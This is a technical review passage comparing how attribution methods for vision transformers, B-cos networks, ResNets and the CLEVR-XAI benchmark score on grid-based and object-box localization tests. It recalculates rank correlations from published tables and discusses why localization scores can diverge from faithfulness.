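*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of grid and object targets. It scores maps from seven attribution methods on four vision transformers, using both GridPG and the energy pointing game. The two tests differ only in their targets and photographs.

The paper's main purpose is to introduce DAVE, an attribution method for transformers. For a given input *X*, each layer of a transformer multiplies the input by a matrix *L(X)*, apart from a constant bias. The matrix itself depends on the input, because attention weights change from picture to picture, so the layer's derivative has two parts:

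$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)\big)X$$

The first part is what the layer does to this input, and the second is how the matrix would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE drops the second part because it can turn tiny perturbations into speckle. It repeats the calculation on 50 rotated, shifted, flipped and noisy copies of the image, moves each result back into position, averages them and multiplies the average by the pixel values. Averaging weakens patterns that stay fixed to the transformer's patches when the image moves.

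### The targets and the photographs

Wróbel and colleagues use the official ImageNet boxes as the energy target. If a photograph has several boxes for its class, the target is all of them together. They test on the ImageNet validation set but don't report how many images they used. The full set has 50,000 photographs, and according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), every one has boxes around all objects of its class.

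Wróbel and colleagues built 500 grids of 2 × 2 photographs for GridPG, which gives 2,000 maps per method and network if each class in a grid gets its own map. They describe GridPG in the main text as a check on the map's highest point, but according to their appendix, both tests measure the share of positive attribution inside the target.

The photographs in the two tests differ in difficulty. GridPG includes only images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, and the paper mentions no such filter for the energy test. Objects are probably also smaller in the grids, because the networks take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels and a grid scaled to that size leaves each photograph 112 × 112 pixels, or 7 × 7 patches.

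### Scores on four networks

All four networks are base-size transformers with 16-pixel patches, and they differ mainly in training. ViT-B/16 is the standard version, DeiT and DeiT-III were trained with later recipes, and DINO was trained without labels. Wróbel and colleagues froze DINO and trained a linear classifier on top of it.

Two of the methods are new to this report. LeGrad takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention maps and sums the results across layers. Chefer-LRP weights the attention maps by their gradients and combines them through the network. Both produce one value per patch, and Wróbel and colleagues smoothly enlarged the resulting maps to the size of the image.

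Each cell gives the GridPG score, then the energy score, in percent:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 32.67 / 55.33 | 30.25 / 62.72 | 30.01 / 67.32 | 33.28 / 69.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 / 58.51 | 36.11 / 64.22 | 31.68 / 68.12 | 36.98 / 72.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 / 56.02 | 30.18 / 60.78 | 31.48 / 68.10 | 33.13 / 70.93 |
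| LeGrad | 47.71 / 80.06 | 42.58 / 77.83 | 34.62 / 77.54 | 28.96 / 82.26 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 / 60.75 | 54.63 / 68.16 | 53.84 / 77.65 | 37.49 / 75.98 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 / 80.82 | 55.47 / 79.62 | 52.27 / 81.94 | 49.99 / 81.56 |
| DAVE | 60.19 / 78.60 | 63.52 / 82.23 | 65.76 / 82.43 | 51.33 / 83.38 |
| Rank correlation between the tests | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

The correlations are new calculations from the published scores. The one for DINO works out as follows:

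| Method | Place on GridPG | Place on energy | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LeGrad | 7 | 2 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{7 \times (49 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{192}{336} \approx 0.43$$

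LeGrad accounts for 25 of the 32. Without it, the correlation among the other six methods on DINO is 0.94.

DAVE has the highest GridPG score on all four networks and the highest energy score on three. On ViT-B/16 it ranks third on energy, 2.22 points behind Chefer-LRP and 1.46 behind LeGrad. Wróbel and colleagues call it "competitive" there, which is fair for gaps this small, but the top method for ViT-B/16 still differs between the two tests.

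With seven methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the two DeiT networks reach it. Even those two correlations are high largely because Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad take the last three places under both tests, as they do on every network except DINO. Among the four methods designed for transformers, the correlation is −0.6 on ViT-B/16, 0.8 on both DeiT networks and 0.4 on DINO. Four methods are too few for a reliable estimate, but these are the ones a user would seriously consider, and the two tests often rank them differently.

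LeGrad and AttnLRP change rank the most between GridPG and energy, in opposite directions. LeGrad ranks higher on energy than on GridPG for three networks and the same on DeiT-III, while AttnLRP ranks lower on energy for all four. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scores nearly 11 points above LeGrad on GridPG but more than 19 points below it on energy.

### Why the tests agree and disagree

A rough model helps to separate the possible causes. Suppose a share *u* of a map's attribution is spread evenly over the whole image and the rest lies on objects. In a grid, let *k* be the part of the object attribution that lies on the right object. If the box covers a share *t* of an ordinary photograph, the expected scores are

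$$\text{energy} = (1-u) + ut \qquad\quad \text{GridPG} = (1-u)k + \frac{u}{4}$$

Reducing the noise *u* raises the energy score, and it also raises GridPG if the class-specificity *k* is above 1/4. This would explain why the three speckled gradient methods do badly on both tests. Class-specificity affects only GridPG.

The box size *t* affects only the energy score, where it also sets the chance level. The 2014 ImageNet paper reports that, in an average category, one object fills 35.8% of the image and a photograph contains 1.61 such objects, so the combined boxes must usually cover somewhat more than 35.8%. Nishankar and colleagues found an average of 59% on their ImageNet photographs, but they drew a single rectangle around all the objects, so *t* is probably between 35.8% and 59%.

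This range is wide enough to affect whether the weaker scores beat chance. Input×Gradient's 55.33% on ViT-B/16 would be well above chance if the boxes covered 36% of the image and below chance if they covered 59%. The scores also can't be compared with those from *Score-CAM*, although Wróbel and colleagues cite its protocol, because Wang and colleagues used only photographs with a single box and left out large objects. The DAVE paper mentions neither restriction.

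Chance levels partly explain why the energy scores are higher and closer together, but they can't change the order of the methods. On DeiT-III, the seven methods' scores span 36 points on GridPG and 15 on energy.

The published scores give two values per method, which is enough to solve for *u* and *k* if we assume a box size. For LeGrad on DINO, *k* is between 0.30 and 0.32 for any box size from 36% to 59%. So LeGrad appears to find objects well but to divide its attribution almost evenly among the four photographs in a grid. For DAVE on the same network, *k* is between 0.61 and 0.69.

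The model fails for AttnLRP on ViT-B/16 because it would require *k* > 1. AttnLRP's off-object attribution therefore can't be spread evenly over the grid. Much of it probably lies in the background of the correct photograph, which only the energy test penalizes. Alternatively, AttnLRP's maps may be cleaner on the confidently classified photographs that GridPG uses.

Position may also matter, because objects tend to be central and a map that highlights the middle of the image does well on energy. The same map would score 25% on a 2 × 2 grid, where the four cells meet at the centre. Wróbel and colleagues don't include a centre baseline, which would show how much this central bias helps the smoother maps.

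The paper doesn't test any of these explanations directly. Its pictures show DAVE's maps becoming cleaner at each step, but it gives no localization scores for the intermediate maps, so the effect of noise on the two tests remains unmeasured. The evidence for class-specificity is also indirect. LeGrad's maps can differ between classes because they use the gradient of a particular class score, unlike the class-blind attention maps that *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) describes. But the near-chance score on DINO suggests that LeGrad's maps differ little in practice.

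Testers could settle much of this by measuring, in each grid, both the share of attribution inside the correct cell and the share inside the object's bounding box, which ImageNet already provides. Dividing the box share by the cell share would show how well a map locates the object within the correct photograph, with both measurements taken from the same images and the same map.

It would also be useful to test against object masks, which ImageNet-S could supply. DAVE's main claimed advantage is pixel-level detail, whereas Chefer-LRP and LeGrad start from 14 × 14 patches. The box does not penalize attribution that spills slightly over an object's outline, so it may hide an advantage that DAVE has on ViT-B/16.

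Wróbel and colleagues also report a test on ViT-B/16 that uses no target region. They removed pixels from the least to the most important and tracked the class probability. The probability fell more slowly with DAVE's maps than with those of Chefer-LRP or LeGrad, the two methods that beat DAVE on energy. This is some evidence that DAVE's lower energy score on this model doesn't mean it is worse at finding what the network used. But the evidence is limited, because images with blanked-out pixels are unnatural and the network's response to them can be hard to interpret.

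### Networks that supply their own explanations

B-cos networks replace ordinary linear layers with layers that push the weights to align with the input. For a given image, the whole network reduces to a single matrix applied to the input, and each pixel's contribution to the result serves as the explanation. These networks don't need a separate attribution method, but they can still be used with one.

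Earlier papers relied on GridPG to show how well B-cos explanations localize. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) found that no other method tested explained B-cos networks better, and that keeping only the roughly 11,300 highest-scoring pixels improved localization further. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* found that no method applied to conventional transformers located the right cell as well as the B-cos explanations did.

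Wróbel and colleagues scored two B-cos transformers on both tests. The second has a convolutional stem, a few convolutional layers that process the image before the transformer does. Each cell again gives GridPG, then energy:

| Explanation | B-cos-ViT | B-cos-ViT-C (with stem) |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 55.71 / 65.29 | 55.38 / 66.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57.98 / 65.33 | 57.68 / 67.75 |
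| SmoothGrad | 60.27 / 68.16 | 61.30 / 69.59 |
| B-cos | 79.67 / 69.41 | 87.66 / 75.61 |
| DAVE | 84.00 / 78.55 | 88.43 / 79.63 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns of scores, so the rank correlation between the tests is 1 for both networks, but the gaps between methods are very different. On B-cos-ViT, the network's own B-cos explanation scores 19.4 points higher than SmoothGrad on GridPG but only 1.25 points higher on energy. DAVE scores higher than the B-cos explanation by 4.33 points on GridPG and by 9.14 on energy.

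The likely reason is that the B-cos explanation highlights the right photograph but leaves scattered attribution on the background inside it. GridPG doesn't penalize this, and DAVE's averaging removes some of it. The pictures in the DAVE paper fit this account, because the B-cos maps look noisy on the network without the stem. Schiele, Tabor and colleagues' slides on the method, *DAVE* (2026), describe B-cos transformers as relying on the stem for good explanations. The scores are consistent with this, since the stem adds 8.0 points on GridPG and 6.2 on energy to the B-cos explanation, but only 4.4 and 1.1 to DAVE.

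The reversal is larger between B-cos and conventional networks. On GridPG, the B-cos explanation scores 79.67%, while the best score on any conventional network in the paper is 65.76%. On energy, it scores 69.41%, and the version with the stem scores 75.61%. Both are below the scores of LeGrad, Chefer-LRP and DAVE on all four conventional networks. The finding that B-cos transformers localize better than conventional ones therefore depends on using a grid.

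This doesn't show that the B-cos explanations are wrong, because the networks are different and a B-cos network may really use more of the background. The energy scores can't distinguish background use from noise.

*Align Once to Explain* (2026) also finds a large B-cos advantage on GridPG. Explanations of its B-cos networks score between 78% and 83%, while AttnLRP scores between 48% and 65% on the conventional networks the B-cos networks were trained to match. The paper has no energy test, so it can't show whether the advantage would hold for a different target.

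### Scores from the authors of a competing method

The DAVE results come from the people who designed DAVE, and one of them, Bernt Schiele, also helped design GridPG. Nothing suggests that they scored the methods unfairly, and they published the energy result even though DAVE lost. But they had more freedom to adjust DAVE than to adjust the other methods. They gave DAVE a different noise scheme for B-cos networks than for conventional ones because it worked better, whereas the other methods mostly ran with default settings.

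DAVE also averages over 50 altered copies of each image. Wróbel and colleagues didn't apply the same averaging to Chefer-LRP or AttnLRP, though it might help any method, so we can't tell how much of DAVE's lead comes from the averaging and how much from splitting the derivative.

Some of DAVE's leads are small: 1.79 points on GridPG for ViT-B/16, 1.35 on GridPG for DINO and 0.49 on energy for DeiT-III. The paper gives no confidence intervals. *Align Once to Explain* also ran GridPG on a supervised ViT-B/16, which allows a partial check. It reports 55.80% for AttnLRP and 43.06% for Integrated Gradients, while Wróbel and colleagues report 58.40% and 39.86%. The order is the same, but the scores differ by about three points, which is more than DAVE's lead over AttnLRP on that network.

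The check isn't independent, because the Max-Planck-Institut für Informatik's *Siddhartha Gairola (PhD Student)* page lists both papers among Gairola's publications. It is still useful for LeGrad, which scores between 31% and 37% on three sizes of DINOv3, a newer network that also learned without labels. LeGrad's poor GridPG result on DINO is therefore probably not specific to one network or one set of grids.

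DAVE is Wróbel and colleagues' own method. Without it, the correlations across the other six methods are 0.83 on ViT-B/16, 0.94 on both DeiT networks and 0.09 on DINO, so the disagreement on DINO is greater than with DAVE included. The opposite movements of LeGrad and AttnLRP don't depend on DAVE, and Wróbel and colleagues had no obvious reason to favor either method, since they designed neither.

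## Whether training changes raise scores on every test

The comparisons so far changed the attribution method and kept the network fixed. This section covers comparisons that keep the method and change the network, which show whether a gain on one localization test appears on the others. Gairola and colleagues provide the largest set of these in *How to Probe*. They freeze a pretrained network (the backbone) and retrain only the classification head, the small final part that turns the backbone's features into class scores.

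### Two losses for the same head

Researchers usually train classifiers with softmax cross-entropy. Softmax turns the class scores *z_k* into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is low when the correct class *c* gets a high probability:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Binary cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), gives each class its own probability, which should be high for the correct class and low for each of the others:

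$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(z_c) - \sum_{k \neq c} \log\big(1 - \sigma(z_k)\big)$$

Adding a constant δ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, e^δ, so the first loss stays the same. The second loss changes, because a higher score for a wrong class always increases it.

In a linear head, each score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, so the softmax cross-entropy doesn't change. But most attribution methods use these weights, so their maps change. Setpal and Liu (2026) prove a version of this in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose values add up to the class score. They show that adding any one map to the maps of all classes leaves the softmax probabilities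 unchanged.

If a map on a 3 × 3 grid gives 5 units of attribution to the correct cell and 2 to each of the other eight, its GridPG score is 5/21, or 24%. Subtracting 1.5 units from every cell in the map of every class leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the score to 3.5/7.5, or 47%.

Gairola and colleagues construct two heads that give identical predictions for every input. In their example, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores 65.7% on GridPG with one head and 11.9% with the other.

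Binary cross-entropy should help especially on grids. Under softmax, a photograph of a dog can add to the "cat" score as long as it adds more to the "dog" score. Binary cross-entropy pushes the "cat" score below zero on every dog photograph, and the wrong cells of a grid contain photographs of other classes like these. In a single photograph, the object and its background appear together during training, so the loss trains a head less directly to separate them.

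### Large gains on grids

The experiments cover ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 backbones, along with B-cos versions of both architectures. Some backbones learned from class labels. Others learned without them, using DINO or the related methods MoCo and BYOL, and CLIP learned to match images with text. For GridPG, Gairola and colleagues built 500 grids of 3 × 3 ImageNet photographs for each model, so the chance level is 11%. These are their ResNet-50 scores with softmax cross-entropy, then with binary cross-entropy:

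| Backbone training | LRP, conventional network | B-cos explanation, B-cos network |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9% → 32% | 15% → 87% |
| MoCov2 | 50% → 80% | 48% → 81% |
| BYOL | 48% → 66% | 43% → 71% |
| DINO | 52% → 92% | 43% → 80% |
| CLIP | 19% → 51% | – |

Classification accuracy barely moved. On the supervised conventional network it went from 75.5% to 75.6%, and on the DINO one from 71.2% to 70.6%.

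The supervised scores under softmax are surprisingly low. Grad-CAM got only 16% on the conventional network, although Rao and colleagues had found that it localizes well on GridPG when applied to the final layer of ordinary convolutional networks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may explain the difference. Among heads that produce the same softmax probabilities, the one with the smallest weights has weight vectors that average to zero across classes, so weight decay discourages a large shift common to all classes. Weight decay is standard in ImageNet training, but Gairola and colleagues trained their heads without it, so the benefit of binary cross-entropy might be smaller for classifiers trained in the usual way.

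They also didn't test whether subtracting the average map over all classes improves the softmax maps. Setpal and Liu use this correction, which removes any shift common to all classes without retraining. If it reproduced most of the gain, the softmax head would already have contained the class-specific information, but the original maps would not have shown it.

### Small gains on boxes

For the vision transformers, the paper gives both GridPG scores and energy scores on ImageNet's boxes, which makes it possible to compare the two gains directly. CGW1 is its label for a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that passes relevance back through the attention layers, and CausalX estimates how much hiding parts of the image affects the prediction. Each cell gives the change in GridPG, then the change in the energy score, in percentage points:

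| Method | Supervised | DINO | MoCov3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGW1 | +15.7 / +1.1 | +11.7 / +0.2 | +4.4 / +0.4 |
| CausalX | +0.7 / +0.2 | +5.3 / +0.9 | +3.8 / +0.1 |
| Attention Rollout | +0.4 / +0.6 | +4.8 / −0.3 | +3.3 / +0.4 |

The CGW1 loss raises DINO's GridPG score from 31% to 43%, but its energy score on the box test only rises from 77.5% to 77.7%. Someone who saw only the box test would conclude that the loss made no difference.

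Both scores rise in eight of the nine cases. The exception is Attention Rollout on DINO, where the paper prints the change as +0.3 but its reported scores fall from 76.8% to 76.5%. The sizes of the gains on the two tests are only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.20 across the nine cases, calculated from the published figures.

Attention Rollout's scores shouldn't have changed, because the method uses only attention weights, which belong to the frozen backbone. Both heads should therefore produce the same map, and that map should score at chance on the grids. The paper doesn't explain the changes, but they could have occurred if the code used a class-specific variant. Without Attention Rollout, the correlation is 0.67, but this is based on six cases, and several of their energy gains are only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

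CGW1's energy score rises by 1.5 to 2.3 points for objects whose boxes cover less than a quarter of the image, compared with 0.2 to 1.1 points across all sizes. When a box fills most of the photograph, nearly all the attribution falls inside it whichever head the network uses, so the score has little room to rise.

### Gains that appear on only one test

On ResNet-50, training with binary cross-entropy raised the box energy score in 11 of 12 combinations of backbone and attribution method for B-cos networks, and in 9 of 12 for conventional ones. The exceptions all used Grad-CAM. On conventional self-supervised backbones, Grad-CAM also fails to improve consistently on GridPG, so its results on the two tests are similar. The results differ more for Input×Gradient, whose energy scores seem to have risen on these backbones without a consistent rise on GridPG.

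The results are less consistent on pixel deletion, which removes the least important pixels first. For conventional ResNet-50 backbones, Gairola and colleagues found a consistent benefit only with LRP. Integrated Gradients and LIME also localized better on the grids, but their deletion results were mixed. With Grad-CAM on B-cos networks, confidence dropped less under the softmax head, even though the binary head gave better GridPG scores on most backbones.

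The deletion curves come from networks with different heads, so confidence could fall more slowly either because the map ranks pixels better or because the new head is less sensitive to missing pixels in general. Removing pixels in random order from each network would show how much of the difference comes from the head.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, independently tried a similar change. They froze the backbone, added a second head trained with a class-balanced binary loss, and kept only the positive weights when making the map. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, all their localization scores rose. On ResNet-50, two ImageNet scores moved in opposite directions. The share of images on which a box around the thresholded map reaches an overlap of 0.5 fell from 55.28% to 53.61%, while MaxBoxAccV2, which averages success over a loose, a medium and a strict overlap requirement, rose from 57.04%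 to 57.98%. InceptionV3 showed the same pattern. The changes are small, but the choice of target can't explain their opposite signs, because both scores used the same boxes.

Gairola and colleagues also tested deeper heads. They trained every head for PASCAL VOC and COCO with binary cross-entropy, so the object-box results on those datasets show the effect of head depth but not of the loss. Replacing a single linear layer with a three-layer B-cos head generally improved both grid and box scores. The GridPG score for Integrated Gradients on the conventional DINO backbone rose from 70% to 89%. But for the B-cos explanation of the MoCov2 network, deeper heads raised the GridPG score on ImageNet and lowered the energy score on PASCAL VOC.

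Results differed more between tests for conventional multilayer heads, which raised energy scores on COCO for every method except Grad-CAM, while GridPG scores on ImageNet generally fell. A deeper head may separate objects from background better without making its positive attributions more specific to one class. But the datasets also differ, so the target may not be the cause. The paper charts energy scores for the same heads on ImageNet, which would help settle the question, but doesn't discuss them.

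### Better localization of brain tumours

A localization score can rise without any change in what the network relies on. The two heads with LRP scores of 65.7% and 11.9% make identical predictions, so networks using either head rely on exactly the same evidence.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in brain tumour classification. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, on which experienced radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish meningiomas, gliomas and pituitary tumours. They split the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested on each in turn, so no patient's slices appeared in both training and test data.

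One version of the network was trained with cross-entropy alone, and the other added Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which encourages the heatmap to change in the same way as the image. If a scan is flipped during training, the new heatmap should resemble a flipped copy of the original heatmap more than the heatmaps of other scans. Neither version used the tumour masks during training.

Akter and colleagues scored the Grad-CAM maps against the masks and ran three faithfulness tests. Insertion starts from a baseline image and restores the most highlighted pixels first, so the class probability should climb quickly. Deletion removes those pixels first, so the probability should fall quickly. The region-removal test does the same with 70 superpixels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five folds:

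| Test | Cross-entropy | With CGC | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, mask | 27.24 ± 3.76% | 36.02 ± 4.00% | CGC |
| Relevance mass, mask | 11.17 ± 1.60% | 18.01 ± 2.70% | CGC |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | CGC |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 | cross-entropy |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | tie |

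The pattern also varies by tumour type. For meningioma, CGC does worse on insertion (0.90 against 0.96) but better on deletion (0.41 against 0.69) and region removal (0.53 against 0.44). For glioma, it does better on insertion and slightly worse on region removal.

Neither mask score involves the network, so their agreement shows that the maps moved toward the tumour, both at the peak and overall, but isn't separate evidence that the tumour now matters more to the prediction. The network still trains with softmax, so its Grad-CAM maps can contain a shift common to all three classes. Each position in the final layer also draws on a wide area of the scan, so a highlighted position on the tumour may reflect the surrounding tissue.

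In this dataset, tissue outside the tumour can reveal the tumour type. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, identified the type with high accuracy without any information about the tumour itself. They suggest that the radiologists' choice of slices reveals the type. For instance, a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour will pass through a particular part of the head, which can be recognised from the visible anatomy.

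The results for pituitary tumours fit this explanation. Both networks identify more than 94% of them correctly, yet only 3.21% of the attribution falls on the tumour without CGC and 5.11% with it. Akter and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't prove the networks use other cues, since Grad-CAM could be missing the evidence. But if a network recognises these scans by their anatomy, a map with more attribution on the tumour would score higher against the mask while describing the network less accurately.

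The faithfulness results don't rule out an effect of CGC on reliance either. The insertion and deletion scores each differ by 0.05, which is less than the standard deviation across folds, whereas the mask scores differ by more than twice their standard deviations. The study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The insertion and deletion tests also compare two different networks, so they have the same weakness as pixel deletion in *How to Probe*.

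The experiment covers one dataset, one backbone, one attribution method and one random seed. The five folds show how results vary between patients but not between training runs. Akter and colleagues also did not measure whether CGC made the heatmaps more consistent under flips and crops, which it was designed to do. Their results are a good reason to report localization and faithfulness separately, but they provide little evidence of how often the two diverge.

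### Training with object masks

Some training methods use the annotated region directly. A network trained this way may improve less under other attribution methods than under the one used in training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Where Not to Learn*. Their training penalizes the network when influential regions lie outside the object's mask. It identifies those regions with LIMA, an attribution method that searches for a small set of image regions sufficient to support the prediction.

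They then ran the pointing game with LIMA and with two methods that had played no part in the training: RISE and a gradient-based method (Grad-CAM for ResNet-101, and the related Grad-ECLIP for the other networks). The test used masks on Saliency-Bench, a set of photographs from COCO. These are the mean scores over three training runs, in percent, for ordinary fine-tuning and then for their method:

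| Network | LIMA | RISE | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.67 → 47.33 | 24.00 → 25.33 | 33.53 → 32.87 |
| ViT | 49.33 → 50.31 | 38.00 → 42.00 | 33.95 → 35.57 |
| ResNet-101 | 45.33 → 56.00 | 40.33 → 46.00 | 37.90 → 48.91 |

Scores improved in five of the six combinations with attribution methods not used in training. The ResNet-101 gains are convincing, but most of the others are small compared with the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues also trained networks on the same masks without an attribution penalty, by removing or replacing backgrounds. They report only accuracy for these networks, so it isn't clear whether the pointing scores improved because of the penalty or just from access to the masks.

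XIL, an older training method that penalizes Grad-ECLIP attribution outside the mask, raised the vision transformer's pointing score under one attribution method and lowered it under two others. The score rose from 38% to 44% under RISE but fell from 49.33% to 41.00% under LIMA. It also fell on average under Grad-ECLIP, the method XIL uses in training, although it varied widely between runs. The photographs, masks and scoring rule were the same throughout, so whether XIL improved localization depends on which attribution method is used to measure it.

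Changing the background tests reliance more directly than any of these scores. Setpal and Liu use Waterbirds, a dataset in which training photographs usually show water birds near water and land birds on land. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 gets 98% right on familiar combinations and 41% when the backgrounds are swapped, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. They also train with object masks, but they judge success by accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds and report improvements on several datasets. A similar test on the brain scans would use the radiologists' outlines to replace each tumour with ordinary tissue, then measure how much accuracy falls for models trained with and without CGC.

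## Synthetic tasks with several versions of the correct mask

The object that an annotator outlines in a photograph isn't always what the network used, as the example of the husky in the snow showed. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that detect a herd of sheep in empty green hills. Drawing the outline more carefully doesn't help. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that many ImageNet classes often appear only against specific backgrounds, so the outline of a bird isn't the correct mask for a network that also uses the background.

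Synthetic tasks try to fix the relevant region by design. CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, controls the images and trains a network on them in the usual way. The later AttributionLab also sets the network's weights by hand.

### One question and four masks

CLEVR-XAI consists of questions about 10,000 rendered scenes. Each scene shows 3 to 10 geometric objects with random positions, colours, materials, sizes and shapes. The objects stand on the same grey surface in every scene, so the background shouldn't help answer a question. A small convolutional part of the network processes the image, and later layers compare pairs of positions, taking the question into account. The network correctly answers 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones.

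Simple questions are about a single object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each has two masks, one covering that object and one covering all objects in the scene.

Complex questions can involve several objects. Arras, Osman and Samek's *CLEVR-XAI* (2022), the page that accompanies the dataset, gives the example "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" A short program works out the true answer. It finds the shiny objects, keeps the spheres among them, checks that there is exactly one, collects the other objects of its size, and tests whether there are any. The masks come from the objects that these steps return:

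| Object in the scene | Unique | First-non-empty | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small brown shiny sphere | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Small grey cube, purple cylinder and cyan cube | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Large purple shiny cylinder | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anything else | no | no | no | yes |

"Unique" contains the objects that the program must single out. "First-non-empty" adds the last set of objects that any step returned, and "Union" contains everything that any step returned except the initial list of the whole scene.

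None of these masks is clearly the right one. The network can't answer from the sphere alone, so the Unique mask leaves out necessary evidence. But one other small object is enough for a "yes", so a map that highlights only the sphere and the grey cube could be entirely correct, even though the First-non-empty mask contains two more objects. Leaving those objects out wouldn't lower the map's relevance mass accuracy, but it would lower its relevance rank accuracy, because the map highlights fewer pixels than the mask contains.

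### Scores under each mask

Arras and colleagues tested ten methods and listed excitation backprop, a special case of LRP, separately. These are the mean scores on simple questions that the network answered correctly:

| Method | One object, mass | All objects, mass | One object, rank | All objects, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
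| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

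Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

Arras and colleagues write that the order of methods stays largely the same, but they don't report rank correlations. The rank correlation between the two masks, calculated from the published means, is 0.95 for mass accuracy and 0.79 for rank accuracy. LRP scores highest on both metrics when the mask covers the single object. When it covers all objects, Integrated Gradients leads in mass accuracy by only 0.01, and excitation backprop leads in rank accuracy by only 0.02.

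Using both masks separates attribution that falls outside the objects from attribution that falls on the wrong object. Integrated Gradients puts 97% of its attribution on objects and 71% on the queried object, so about 73% of its on-object attribution (0.71/0.97) is on the right one. The same share is 89% for LRP and 28% for Grad-CAM. The queried object makes up about 16% of the total object area, so Grad-CAM does only somewhat better than an even spread over the objects.

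Integrated Gradients probably has a clean background partly because of its baseline image. The method multiplies each pixel's accumulated derivative by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Arras and colleagues got the best results with a uniform baseline in the average colour of the training images. That colour is close to the grey of the surface, so most background pixels get almost no attribution, regardless of how the network uses them. With a black baseline, the single-object score was only 0.27 under either rule.

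Grad-CAM has two disadvantages in this network. The network's final feature maps work out to 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 330 pixels of the 128 × 128 image, while a small target object covers only 189 on average. The network also computes these maps before it uses the question. The question can therefore affect Grad-CAM's output only by changing the weights of 24 fixed maps, which makes it hard for Grad-CAM to pick out one object among several.

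The two scoring rules, mass accuracy and rank accuracy, agree more closely when the mask contains one object (correlation 0.94) than when it contains all objects (0.76). With all objects in the mask, SmoothGrad and VarGrad rank lower under rank accuracy than under mass accuracy, and Grad-CAM rises from tenth to sixth. Some of this is due to how the maps were processed. The ways of merging colour channels that worked best for mass accuracy squared the values, which concentrates a map. Grad-CAM's map has only one channel, so it didn't go through this step. But that can't be the main reason Grad-CAM does poorly on single objects, because it also comes last there under rank accuracy, which squaring doesn't affect.

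The pattern is similar for complex questions. The table below covers seven of the methods, and each cell gives mass accuracy, then rank accuracy. The correlations are new calculations over all eleven methods.

| Method | Unique | First-non-empty | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.96 / 0.78 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
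| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.97 / 0.74 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 / 0.33 | 0.51 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| Gradient | 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.34 | 0.62 / 0.38 |
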